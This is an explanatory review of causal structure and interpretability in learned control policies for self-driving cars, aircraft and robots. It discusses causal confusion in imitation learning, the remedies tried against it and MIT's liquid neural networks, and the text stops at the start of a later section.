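# Causal structure and the interpretability of learned control policies in flight, driving and robotics

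## What it means for a control policy to follow a causal structure

A control policy is a function that maps what a machine senses to what it does next. In a self-driving car, it turns camera images into steering and braking; in a drone, images and motion readings into thrust; in a robot arm, joint angles and a view of the table into motor commands. Engineers who write such a function by hand know what each command depends on. Training instead fits a learned policy to data, usually as a neural network with a very large number of adjustable weights, and nobody has written down which features of the scene make the car brake. Some researchers argue that a learned policy that depends on the true causes of the right action is easier to inspect, predict and audit than an opaque one. Testing that claim requires a definition of "depends on the true causes", which has more than one meaning in the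 literature.

Control policies are trained mainly by imitation learning or reinforcement learning. Imitation learning fits a policy to the recorded actions of a demonstrator, such as a human driver or drone pilot. Its simplest version, behavioural cloning, treats each recorded moment separately and trains the policy to produce the demonstrator's action from the sensor reading at that moment. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward score, and the training procedure adjusts the policy's weights to increase the total reward. Imitation learning is practical because the machine does not have to run during training. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) notes that it can also reach high proficiency from relatively few demonstrations, though the paper is mostly about its drawbacks.

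Feedback can make a policy's errors compound. On the road, the policy runs in closed loop, which means that its actions change what it senses next, whereas the images in a recording stay the same whatever it outputs. If the car drifts slightly to the left, its camera receives views that a careful human driver may never have recorded. Such a difference between the situations of training and the situations of use is called a distribution shift, and a policy in closed loop can cause one by itself, with no change in weather, road or vehicle. Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, and one mistake can put it in situations its training did not cover for the rest of a run of T steps. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows as T²ε instead of Tε, a bound that Spencer and colleagues take from earlier work by Stéphane Ross and others. For a run of 100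 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to ten expected mistakes instead of a tenth of one.

### Causal models, interventions and three kinds of question

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, giving that variable as a function of its direct causes and of independent noise. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write it as

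$$X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i), \quad i = 1, \dots, n$$

where $PA_i$ stands for the direct causes of $X_i$ (its "parents") and $U_i$ for everything else that bears on it. The sign := is an assignment, as in a computer program, and it runs one way only. The parents and the noise determine $X_i$ and do not merely correlate with it, as *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) explains the notation. An arrow from every parent to its effect turns the equations into a diagram, the causal graph. The graph may contain no circles, which seems to rule out a machine in closed loop. The usual way round this is to give each moment its own variables, so that braking now affects the camera image a moment later and never the image now.

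Two variables can be correlated even if neither causes the other. In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, stork numbers predict human birth rates in Europe reasonably well, but changing the number of storks would not change the birth rate. A third variable, perhaps economic development, may drive both. Such a common cause is called a confounder.

A variable X causes Y, rather than merely correlating with it, if intervening on X changes Y. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, for example, but closing them doesn't stop it. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to the value x from outside the system. It replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the causal graph, it deletes the arrows that lead into X.

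Much of the case for causal policies rests on the assumption that when one line of a causal model changes, the others stay as they were. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different mixes of altitudes, so their overall statistics differ, but altitude should affect temperature in nearly the same way in both. The reverse relation, used to estimate altitude from temperature, shifts with the mix of stations. By the same reasoning, a policy that relies on the causes of the right action should keep behaving as its makers expect in places where a statistical shortcut fails.

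Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts the questions one can put to such a model into three levels:

- Association, or what goes with what: P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where X happened to be x. How often does this car brake when the dashboard light is on?
- Intervention, or what if we act: P(y | do(x)). How often would it brake if a mechanic wired the light to stay on?
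- Counterfactual, or what if it had been otherwise: P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. The light was off last Tuesday and the car did not brake; would it have braked had the light been on?

The order matters because evidence from one level does not generally settle a question at a higher one. Pearl argues that passive observation, however large the data set, does not reveal the effect of an intervention without causal assumptions from outside the data. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) presents the same hierarchy with a column for machine learning. It places supervised learning, which includes behavioural cloning, at association and multi-armed bandits, a very simple kind of trial-and-error learning, at intervention, and it leaves the cell for counterfactuals empty. A cloned policy thus finishes training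 with good results on association, but nearly everything a safety engineer would like to know about it concerns interventions or counterfactuals.

### The surroundings, the demonstrator and the policy

When a paper refers to "the causal structure" in connection with a learned policy, it may mean any of three things. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, supply equations that keep them apart. Leaving out the random seed that each equation also contains, they are

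$$w_t = W(w_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \quad o_t = O(w_t), \quad m_t = M(m_{t-1}, o_t), \quad a_t = A(m_t)$$

The world state w follows from the previous state and the previous action a. The world produces an observation o, which updates the agent's memory m, and the memory determines the next action.

W and O contain the causal structure of the surroundings. For example, a pedestrian who is on the crossing now will probably still be there in a tenth of a second, and pressing the brake pedal lights a lamp. The causal structure of the demonstrator's choices is the human versions of M and A, which determine which of the things in view make the driver brake. Imitation learning leaves W and O unchanged but replaces the human M and A with fitted functions, which are the policy's own causal structure.

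Every network has a causal structure, even one that drives terribly, because a network is a sequence of assignments from input to output. Those assignments determine which inputs change its action and through which internal quantities. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that people can measure and manipulate the smallest variables of a neural network exactly, unlike those of weather, brains or economies, so investigators are unusually well placed to find this structure. Since every network has a causal structure, saying that a policy has one is uninformative. It is informative to say that the policy's structure agrees with the demonstrator's, meaning that the same features of the scene change the actions of both.

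*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) divides the observed variables into an unknown subset that causes the expert's actions and nuisance variables, which may still correlate with those actions in the recordings. To follow the causal structure, a policy must rely on the causes, and relying on a correlated nuisance variable instead is called causal confusion, or causal misidentification. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes this as a mismatch between the inputs that cause the expert's actions and the inputs that cause the imitator's.

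Agreement with the demonstrator is a limited standard because the demonstrator may respond to the wrong things. If a driver brakes for billboards, a policy that copies him faithfully will do the same, correctly reproducing the causes of his braking but misrepresenting the causal structure of traffic. Accurate knowledge of the surroundings is not enough either, since a network may accurately model how pedestrians move without using that model when it brakes.

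### The brake light in numbers

The standard example, from de Haan and colleagues, is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Figures make it easier to see why training could produce a policy that brakes in response to the light rather than to a pedestrian.

Let a recording contain 1,000 frames. The driver brakes in ten separate episodes of ten frames each, always because a pedestrian is ahead and never otherwise, and the light shows what the brake did in the previous frame. With H for the pedestrian, B for the brake, L for the light and t for the frame number,

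$$H_t := f(H_{t-1}, U_t), \quad B_t := H_t, \quad L_t := B_{t-1}$$

The light and braking occur together because a pedestrian who was there one frame ago is usually still there. The causal graph has no arrow from the light to the brake in the same frame.

The rule "brake if the light is on" makes two errors in each of the ten episodes. It misses the first frame, when the driver has just begun to brake and the light is still off, and it brakes on the frame after the episode, when the driver has stopped braking and the light is still on. With 20 errors in all, the rule matches the driver on 98% of frames. The rule "brake if a pedestrian is ahead" needs a detector. If the detector is wrong on 3% of frames, this rule matches the driver on 97%, so the light rule fits the recording better.

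In closed loop the light shows the policy's own last action. The car sets off with the light off, so the light rule does not brake and the light stays off, whether or not there is a pedestrian. If something else had applied the brakes, the rule would have kept them on indefinitely, which is why *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) also lists the case as the latching problem. The pedestrian rule does brake. If its errors are independent, the chance that it misses two given frames in a row is about one in a thousand. If they cluster, it could score the same 97% and miss three of the ten pedestrians entirely, so the score is a poor guide here too. A faster camera makes the comparison even more misleading. At ten times the frame rate, the light rule drives exactly as badly but scores 99.8%, because it makes the same 20 errors in 10,000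 frames.

The table also shows what happens under intervention, with the pedestrians as in the recording. The detector is assumed to fail 3% of the time, whether or not a pedestrian is there and independently of the light.

| | Driver | "Brake if the light is on" | "Brake if a pedestrian is ahead" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the driver on the recording | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| Brakes when the light happens to be on | 90% | 100% | 87.6% |
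| Brakes when the light happens to be off | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Brakes under do(light = on) | 10% | 100% | 12.4% |
| Brakes under do(light = off) | 10% | 0% | 12.4% |

In the log, the driver, the pedestrian rule and the light rule all brake far more often with the light on than with it off. The correlation is nearly as strong for the driver and the pedestrian rule as for the light rule, which uses only the light. Unplugging the bulb, or do(light = off), shows which of them depends on the light. The driver still brakes on the same 100 frames and the pedestrian rule behaves as before, but the light rule never brakes.

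Real training procedures receive all the inputs at once, which makes matters worse here. On the 900 frames with the light off, the detector fires about 36 times, and roughly 27 of those are false alarms, so a rule matches the driver best if it ignores the detector whenever the light is off. The best-fitting rule on both inputs is therefore "brake if the light is on and the detector fires". It agrees with the driver on 98.7% of frames, more than either simple rule, but in closed loop it never starts to brake. De Haan and colleagues also found in experiments that extra information can improve the fit while making the driving much worse. This rule does depend on pedestrians, so an investigator who erased the pedestrian from a frame with the light on would see the braking stop, and might well conclude wrongly that the rule was sound.

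Spencer and colleagues object to calling any of this a causal problem. They say the learner in the 2019 paper's set-ups has access to every relevant variable, so there is no true confounder. They attribute the trouble to a distribution shift driven by feedback, together with too little data or a policy class too narrow to contain the expert. The toy example partly supports them, since with a perfect detector the pedestrian rule scores 100%, more than the light rule, and plain cloning selects it. However, the 2025 paper on confounding treats the hazard that made the expert brake as a hidden common cause of both the braking and the light, and Spencer and colleagues grant that a cause hidden from the learner would do damage even with unlimited data. A detector that is wrong on 3% of frames leaves the pedestrian partly visible and partly hidden, so both descriptions fit. The choice between them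 matters mainly for the remedy, because simulator runs can correct for feedback but do not give a policy information that its sensors never picked up.

The same experiment works on trained networks, including those trained by reinforcement learning rather than imitation. Déletang and colleagues placed two agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at one end of the crossbar. Agent A had trained only in mazes where the floor type, grass or sand, indicated which side the pill was on, while agent B had trained with all four combinations of floor and pill position. Over 1,000 runs, with floor and pill matched as in A's training, both agents went left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left. When the experimenters moved the pill independently of the floor, agent B's probability stayed at 0.996, but agent A's fell to 0.536, close to chance. Changing the floor type changed agent A's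 choice almost every time. The mazes were small grid worlds, and the experimenters already suspected the floor. They note that identifying a confounding feature can be much harder than discovering that there is one.

### Inspecting, predicting and auditing

The claim that a causal policy is easier to understand combines three claims, that it is easier to inspect, easier to predict and easier to audit. A policy can have one of these properties without the others. Inspecting a policy means finding what it depends on, from its weights, its form or experiments on it. Predicting it means foreseeing its action in a new case, such as when a pedestrian steps out at dusk in front of a car with a dead dashboard bulb. Auditing it means checking a claim about it against evidence.

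The rule "brake if the light is on" is short enough to inspect easily, and anyone who knows the state of the light can predict its output without error. Only an audit of the claim "this car brakes for pedestrians" would reveal that the rule depends on the wrong cause. A large network might depend on all the right causes, but through millions of weights that no one can follow. Whether depending on the right causes makes a policy legible is therefore an empirical question that the definition of a causal policy does not settle.

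An audit needs evidence on the same level as the claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) develop this point for language models in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using the refusal of harmful requests as their example. If some internal activity predicts refusal, an investigator may conclude only that refusal is decodable at that point in the network. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, the activity has an effect under the tested conditions, but this does not prove that it is the one mechanism responsible or show how it fares on new attacks. Similarly, a signal inside a car's network may track pedestrians without the brakes depending on it. If editing that signal prevents braking in fifty test scenes, the result shows a dependence in scenes like those.

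Claims about a single accident are counterfactual and require still more information. An engineer with the stored frame and the unchanged network can rerun the frame with the light switched on in the image to learn whether the policy would have braked. Whether the pedestrian would then have escaped also depends on factors outside the network, including the tyres, the stopping distance and which way he jumped.

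*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language processing, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) still uses "faithfulness" in this sense. A faithful explanation of a control policy identifies what actually determined the action. In the fifth frame of a braking episode, with a pedestrian in full view, the caption "braking for the pedestrian" would be a plausible explanation of the light rule's action, because the pedestrian is there and braking is correct. But the caption would be wrong about why the policy braked, and a passenger could not tell.

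Engineers and researchers have tried several ways to produce policies that people can check. Some build the causes into the policy through the training data, objective or architecture, so that it has no need to rely on the brake light. Others fit a causal model to the behaviour of a policy that is already trained. Newer work in driving has the policy output the causes of its decisions in words, along with its planned path. Critics of all these approaches prefer either a policy in a form that anyone can read, such as a decision tree or a short program, or mathematical proof, run-time monitors and testing instead of explanations.

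## Training a policy to depend on the right causes

If a driving policy has learned to brake when a dashboard light comes on, the most direct fix is to train it to brake for the pedestrian instead. Researchers who take this approach expect a policy that uses only the true causes of the right action to be easier to inspect, because it has fewer inputs and so fewer dependences to check. They also expect it to keep working when a correlation in the recordings no longer holds.

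De Haan and colleagues support the second expectation with a proof. They treat any change in what the policy senses as an intervention on its inputs X, so a policy that is right under every change must match the expert's response to every setting of those inputs, p(A | do(X)). Such a policy must ignore the dashboard light, which does not affect what the expert does, and use every input that does. The policy and the expert therefore have the same causal graph, provided that every arrow in a graph produces a measurable dependence. This gives engineers p(A | do(X)) as a target, but recordings provide only p(A | X).

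### When more input makes the policy worse

To provoke the problem, de Haan and colleagues used five standard control tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version of each task, the policy also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a digit printed on the game screen. The comparison version replaced the number with random noise or left out the digit. Both versions used the same networks and demonstrations.

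All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. The policies without the extra input approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, but those with it needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the policy whose input included the digit fitted the held-out demonstrations better than the one without it but played worse.

The same pattern appears in driving even when no one has planted a clue. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results by Dequan Wang and others, who trained two policies in the video game GTA V and gave only one of them the car's past positions. The policy with this history predicted held-back demonstrations better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. When driving in the game, it covered about half the distance, 145 against 269, and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the collision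 counts have wide error margins.

Giving a driving policy past camera frames can make it drive worse, even though two frames show how fast the car in front is moving and a single frame does not. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Two successive frames also reveal what the driver just did, and drivers mostly go on doing what they just did. Suppose a recording shows a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. A policy that repeats the previous action is right at every moment of the recording except when the car drives off. In closed loop, it never drives off. This failure requires only that the expert's actions hardly change from one moment to the next and that the policy can recover the last action from its inputs, with or without a dashboard light.

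Wen and colleagues looked for the habit of copying past actions in six simulated robot bodies, using policies that received the two latest observations. They trained a second network to predict each action from only the nine actions before it. If a clone were copying its past actions, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and in all six tasks they were. The prediction error was about 3 times smaller for the clone than for the expert in HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and about 38 times smaller in Humanoid. Some HalfCheetah clones never started to move. Across the tasks, clones that were more predictable relative to their experts earned a smaller share of the expert's reward. An auditor could run this check on a log of actions without examining the network's internals, but it would only show that the policy repeats itself, not which input lets it do so.

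Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) named the driving version of this habit the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. They trained driving policies on ten hours of demonstrations in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. When the recorded car is stationary, the next action is nearly always to stay stationary, so the policy learns to associate low speed with not accelerating. As a result, the car it controls stops too often and has trouble starting again. Removing the speed input doesn't solve the problem, because the policy needs it to learn when to accelerate or brake. Speed is sometimes a real cause of the driver's action and sometimes a misleading shortcut for predicting it. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) adds that each extra input, such as speed or the last command, spreads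 the training data over more combinations of inputs, so the car is more likely to encounter a combination that was rare in training.

More data of the same kind does not reliably help. Codevilla and colleagues found diminishing returns as they added demonstrations, and performance in unfamiliar surroundings could even fall. Most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, so additional hours mainly add more of those. Larger vision networks did react better to traffic lights and moving objects than the small ones then common. Later systems still needed help to start moving. Transfuser, a driving model that needs roughly a hundred times as much data as an older one called Learning by Cheating, has a hand-written rule that nudges the car forward when it has not moved for 55 seconds. In *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents*, Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues interpret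 this rule as a workaround for causal confusion. None of these experiments involves the much larger robot models that combine vision, language and action, so they do not show whether training at that scale has weakened such shortcuts.

### Finding the causes by trying them out

De Haan and colleagues' three-step method first turns the input into variables that could be causes. Pixels are poor candidates because the same pixel can show the ball in one frame and the background in the next. For the Atari games, they therefore trained a β-VAE, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. A penalty in training encourages each number to capture a separate feature of the scene, which researchers call disentangling. The team used 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown.

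Any subset of those numbers might be the set of true causes, and 30 numbers have more than a billion subsets. Training a separate policy for each is out of the question, so the second step trains one network to stand in for all of them:

$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G]), \qquad G \in \{0,1\}^n$$

G is a mask, a row of ones and zeros with one entry per variable. The training procedure repeatedly draws a new mask at random. Multiplying X by G entry by entry sets the masked variables to zero. The network also receives G, so it can distinguish a variable that really is zero from one that the mask has switched off. After training, an engineer can choose any mask and obtain a policy that depends only on the variables that mask leaves on.

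The third step chooses the mask, which requires running the policy instead of relying only on the recordings. In the version called policy execution, the algorithm draws a mask, runs the resulting policy for a whole episode and notes the total reward. It then fits a linear regression of reward on the mask entries, which gives each variable a weight, and favours variables with high weights when it draws later masks. In the brake-light example, masks that include the light would fit the recordings well but fail on the road, so the light's weight would fall. The regression makes the search feasible because it estimates 30 weights instead of testing a billion masks, but it assumes that the variables' contributions to the reward are additive.

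Alternatively, the algorithm can run a mixture of the masked policies, find the situations in which they disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there. It then gives more probability to the masks whose policies' actions match the expert's answers. This method doesn't need a reward score, but an expert must be available to answer questions.

De Haan and colleagues used MountainCar to test whether statistics on the recordings alone could identify the causes. The planted nuisance variable shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's action, more than one of the two true causes did (0.377). Standard discovery algorithms correct for common causes by measuring how much information a variable still shares with the action once the previous state and action are known. With this correction, all three variables dropped below 0.03 bits, and the algorithm would have identified none of them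 as a cause. The correction fails because the car's previous state and action almost completely determine its present state, which therefore adds little information.

On MountainCar and Hopper, policy execution recovered the correct set of causes and came close to the reward of the control policies after tens of episodes. GAIL, which learns by matching whole trajectories, needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. Expert queries also found the right causes in both tasks. DAgger, the usual way of querying an expert, took hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. In the Atari games, expert queries did not work, but policy execution matched the control policy on Pong and UpNDown and improved on the confused policy in Enduro, though compressing the image had already lowered every policy's reward.

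The method depends heavily on the first step. When the experimenters rotated MountainCar's three variables so that each one mixed causes with nuisance variables, the reward fell from −137 to −145 under policy execution and from −140 to −165 under expert queries. A mask also doesn't help with the inertia problem, because it either keeps the speedometer or removes it, and the car needs the speedometer for some decisions but should ignore it for others.

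The chosen mask is the most useful result for inspection, because it shows which variables the policy can depend on. De Haan and colleagues checked the mask for Pong by replacing every variable marked as a nuisance with a random value and rebuilding the image. The printed digit changed, but the ball and paddles stayed where they were. With a random mask of the same size, the ball and paddles changed too. This tests the claim that the policy uses the right information, and a person can see the result at a glance. But the game was simple, and the researchers had added the nuisance themselves, so they knew which digit to look for.

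### Remedies for copying and inertia

If engineers know in advance which shortcut to expect, they can train against it without running the policy. Wen and colleagues do this for policies that copy their previous action. They split the policy into an encoder, which turns recent observations into internal features, and a decoder, which turns those features into an action. A third network, the adversary, is trained to predict the previous action from the features, and training penalises the encoder when those predictions are accurate.

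Removing all information about the previous action from the features would ruin the policy, because the previous action and the next one are usually almost the same, so the features would also lose what the policy needs to predict the next action. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action, and the encoder is penalized only for what its features reveal about the previous action beyond what the next action already reveals. Wen and colleagues report significantly better performance on a range of simulated tasks when learning from demonstrations alone.

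Codevilla and colleagues address inertia more indirectly. They train their network to predict the car's speed from the camera image as well as produce the controls, using the same visual features for both tasks. This encourages features related to how fast a car should be moving, such as free road ahead or the state of a traffic light, so the speedometer is no longer the only source of that information. Both remedies aim to improve task performance, and neither gives an inspector a list of causes like the Pong mask, because the correction exists only in the policy's weights.

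In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) use an existing imitation model to plan the path and a short list of causes to set the speed. A β-VAE compresses an overhead picture of the surrounding vehicles into 128 variables. They test whether each variable's past improves the prediction of the car's future speed, a criterion known as Granger causality. Only two passed. A small network predicts the next speed from the last three values of those two variables, and a controller applies the throttle or brake to reach it.

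Samsami and colleagues counted a navigation task as a failure if the car hit another car or stood almost still for at least 15 seconds before time ran out. Across 100 tasks in the CARLA town that supplied the training data, the model failed in 20%, compared with 65% for the imitation model it builds on, and failures from inertia fell from 40% to 6%. In a second town, it failed in 38% of tasks, compared with 74% for the imitation model.

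Very little of this improvement comes from selecting causes. A version that fed all 128 variables to the speed predictor failed in 22% of tasks in the first town and 42% in the second, close enough to the rates with selection that the differences could be chance. Replacing the disentangling VAE with an ordinary one raised the failure rates to 81% and 78%. Selection helped more when the researchers moved to a third town and retrained on only 100 samples. There, the policy failed in 29% of tasks with selection and 38% with all 128 variables. This fits the claim that causal policies transfer well to new environments, since a predictor with two inputs has less to relearn.

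Selection matters more for inspection, because two variables are easier to examine than 128. Samsami and colleagues varied one at a time, rebuilt the picture, and found that one changes the positions of the cars in front and behind, while the other changes the number of cars in front. They concede that the variables are not cleanly separated. A more serious problem is that the input omits the traffic light. They left it out because in their busy towns a car was usually waiting in front near the lights. The selected causes therefore include a correlate of the red light, the waiting car, and on an empty road the speed predictor would have no sign that the light was red.

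### Borrowing the driver's eyes

Biswas and colleagues use the demonstrator's gaze to identify the causes of an action, instead of inferring them from the driving data. Drivers tend to look at what matters for their next action, and an eye tracker can record this with little extra effort. Seven licensed drivers wearing a virtual-reality headset drove in the CARLA simulator, producing about 70 minutes of usable driving data with gaze.

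The researchers used the recordings to retrain Learning by Cheating, a policy that also had trouble starting and stopping. They had examined it with a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect a network's output. To make the map, they blurred one patch of the image at a time and measured how much the output changed. In a scene where the car stopped at a red light and then failed to restart, most of the sensitivity was at the base of the traffic light's pole. The retraining adds a penalty that uses the same kind of blur. It makes two copies of each image, one blurred where the driver looked and one blurred everywhere else, and pushes the network to react more to the first.

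The table gives the driving score (maximum 100) and the overlap between the policy's saliency map and human gaze (maximum 1). Mixed data combines the human drives with drives by a scripted autopilot.

| Retraining | Driving score | Overlap with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.01 | 0.13 |
| Human drives, gaze penalty only | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Human drives, imitation and gaze | 4.82 | 0.19 |
| Mixed data, imitation only | 7.81 | 0.12 |
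| Mixed data, imitation and gaze | 9.61 | 0.18 |
| Autopilot drives with synthetic gaze, imitation and gaze | 10.76 | 0.13 |

On the mixed data, adding gaze improves both driving and the match between the policy's sensitivity and human gaze. Across the whole table, however, the policy with the closest match can hardly drive, and the best driver matches human gaze no better than the original policy did. The best driver was trained with synthetic gaze from a program that mostly fixates on the highest item in a fixed ranking, with the vehicle ahead first, then pedestrians, stop signs and traffic lights. The ranking is in effect a handwritten list of causes. Biswas and colleagues offer this as the reason the synthetic gaze worked, calling it a cleaner signal, but they did not train a policy on the same drives without gaze, so the drives themselves may explain part of the gain.

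The overlap figure is the closest measure here of whether the policy depends on the right objects, but it is a weak one. Training and measurement use the same blur, so a better overlap partly reflects what the training optimised. Gaze is also only correlated with the causes of drivers' actions. Drivers glance at things that do not affect them and notice others in their peripheral vision, which the researchers admit their method misses.

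### Causal rewards for a stuck vehicle

Policies trained by reinforcement learning also get stuck. *CRRL* (Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen, 2026) started with a CARLA policy that was stalled between 27% and 67% of the time, depending on the road layout. It combined this policy with a rule-based recovery module that takes over when the car collides, leaves the road or stands still for a long time, and tries short forward and reverse manoeuvres.

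The causal part is a Bayesian network, a causal graph with a table of probabilities at each variable. The researchers drew its arrows from their knowledge of driving and filled in the tables from driving logs. For any candidate action it returns an estimated probability of failure, and during recovery the policy receives an extra reward of

$$0.5 \times (1 - P(\text{failure} \mid a, s))$$

for taking action a in state s. This is an ordinary conditional probability, not one under do(a), and Fatima and colleagues describe it as an approximation to causal reasoning.

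In the main comparison, the original policy and the causally trained one use the same recovery module. Over 20 episodes per layout, the causally trained policy drove further on every layout: 38.8 metres against 22.3 on a straight road, 47.7 against 33.0 at a roundabout and 23.7 against 9.5 at a T-junction. Ten of the 15 differences tested across the three layouts were statistically significant, before any correction for the number of tests.

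It is doubtful how much of that is due to causality, because the trained policy had up to 2,000 episodes of practice with the recovery module and the original had none. Fatima and colleagues list this as a threat to their conclusion. Their design lacks the third policy needed to settle it, one that practised with the module but without the causal reward. The system is also far from roadworthy. The trained policy with recovery had between 155% and 607% more collisions than the original policy driving alone, which the researchers attribute mainly to the recovery manoeuvres.

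The result most relevant to inspection comes from a condition in which the Bayesian network stayed active on the road and chose the recovery manoeuvre with the lowest estimated risk. An engineer could therefore see why the car reversed straight back instead of to the left. Choosing manoeuvres this way made almost no measurable difference to the driving compared with cycling through them in a fixed order. Fatima and colleagues take this as a sign that training had moved the causal knowledge into the policy's weights. If they are right, that knowledge is now in a form nobody can read, and a developer who cares only about driving performance would drop the Bayesian network, whose tables anyone can read.

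### Making the explanation itself have an effect

None of these projects had anyone inspect a policy before and after the treatment, and nearly all the numbers they report are task scores. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, measure the explanation instead. They study policies whose actions are explained using concepts such as "climb" or "left turn". A network can detect these concepts accurately without using them to choose its actions.

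Their system, CCW-Net, keeps the lower layers of a trained policy frozen and replaces the top. An encoder fills one slot per concept with a short vector, whose length shows whether the concept is present and whose direction shows how. A new output layer, h, computes the action from the slots alone, so nothing can reach the action by another route. Training then adds penalties that tie the slots to the action. The penalty for necessity is

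$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j:\,c_j=0} \big\| h(M_{j\leftarrow \tilde{M}_j}) - h(M) \big\|^2\Big]$$

where M is the set of slots, c_j = 0 means that concept j is absent, and the tilde marks a made-up value that the slot might have held had the concept been present. If the aircraft is not diving, writing "dive" into the empty slot should leave the command alone. Other penalties require that the present concepts suffice to produce the expert's action, that their contributions add up, and that each present concept carries a fair share.

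To score a model, Rountree and colleagues compare test cases that differ in one concept, such as climbing versus diving. They swap the contents of the slots between the cases and record how far each swap moves the command. The score is the share of this movement that comes from concepts that are present, counting only slots whose own concept is the same in both cases. A perfect score is 100%, because absent concepts should contribute nothing.

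One test used a simulated aircraft that follows another through manoeuvres, with four concepts from pilots' vocabulary, two of them present at any time. CCW-Net scored 94.5%. CW-Net, an earlier design by Kenny and others, scored 50.0%, the result expected if influence were spread evenly over all four slots. Yet CW-Net recognised the concepts with more than 90% accuracy, and its control error was slightly lower than CCW-Net's. In a car-racing game with three concepts, one present at a time, CCW-Net scored 89.8% and CW-Net 33.1%. CCW-Net's higher score in the game came with an action error about 28 times as large as CW-Net's, though Rountree and colleagues say that both policies got round the track.

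Most of the improvement comes from the architecture. Without the causal penalties, CCW-Net still scored 88.1% on the aircraft and 87.5% in the game, where the difference from the full model is well within the margin of error. The penalties also need clean labels. In a separate set of runs, mislabelling 10% of the training data cut the aircraft score from 97.3% to 71.6% but hardly changed concept-recognition accuracy, so checking that accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Disentangling the variables, as some earlier methods do, does not guarantee that the policy uses the relevant ones. A model with near-perfect disentanglement scores reached only 47.6%.

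This directly improves how well an explanation matches what the policy computes, and it is the only one of these methods that measures the match. The measurement covers the path from the concepts to the action but not the path from the camera to the concepts, and Rountree and colleagues accordingly limit their claims to effects inside the wrapper. Suppose such a system had a slot for "pedestrian ahead" that had come to respond to the dashboard light during training. The slot could carry the entire effect on the brakes and receive a perfect score while the car still braked for the light.

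## Liquid neural networks and the claim of causal flight control

The methods described so far all add something to ordinary training, such as a mask, an adversary, gaze data or a penalty. Ramin Hasani, Daniela Rus and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) claim that their "liquid" networks need none of these, and learn the true causal structure of a navigation task just by imitating recordings. *These neural networks know what they're doing* (Zewe, 2021), an article from MIT's news office, quotes Hasani as saying that "we can know and point out how they function". If they are right, an engineer could get a policy that is both causal and interpretable just by choosing the architecture.

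### A lane-keeping controller with 19 neurons

The claim grew out of a small network trained to keep a car in its lane, described in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020). Convolutional layers, the usual kind for images, reduce each camera frame to 32 numbers, and 19 neurons with 253 connections turn those numbers into a steering command. The neurons are arranged in four sparsely connected layers, based on the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. The paper calls this design a neural circuit policy (NCP).

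The NCP's main competitor was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a standard recurrent network. Recurrent networks carry a memory from frame to frame, and the LSTM uses learned gates to control what that memory keeps. Yuan (2020) reports that the NCP's control part was 970 times sparser than the LSTM's. The LSTM predicted the recorded steering best, but Lechner and colleagues found that it did not drive properly under disturbances.

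A network of 19 neurons is small enough for a person to plot and inspect the activity of every neuron. Lechner and colleagues did this for a drive, recording each neuron's output and how fast it was responding. In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani says that his team could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision, and that the network focused on the curbside and the horizon. MIT CSAIL's announcement, *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*, likewise presents the system as understandable rather than a black box.

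However, the count of 19 neurons leaves out the convolutional layers. Zewe gives the example of a network that keeps its lane by watching the bushes beside the road. The convolutional layers determine whether one of the 32 numbers tracks the edge of the lane or the bushes, so someone could understand all 19 neurons perfectly and still not know which it tracks. Hasani told Zewe that the focus on the road was "a cool observation" that the team had not quantified, and that they then looked for a mathematical reason for it.

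### Neurons that change their speed

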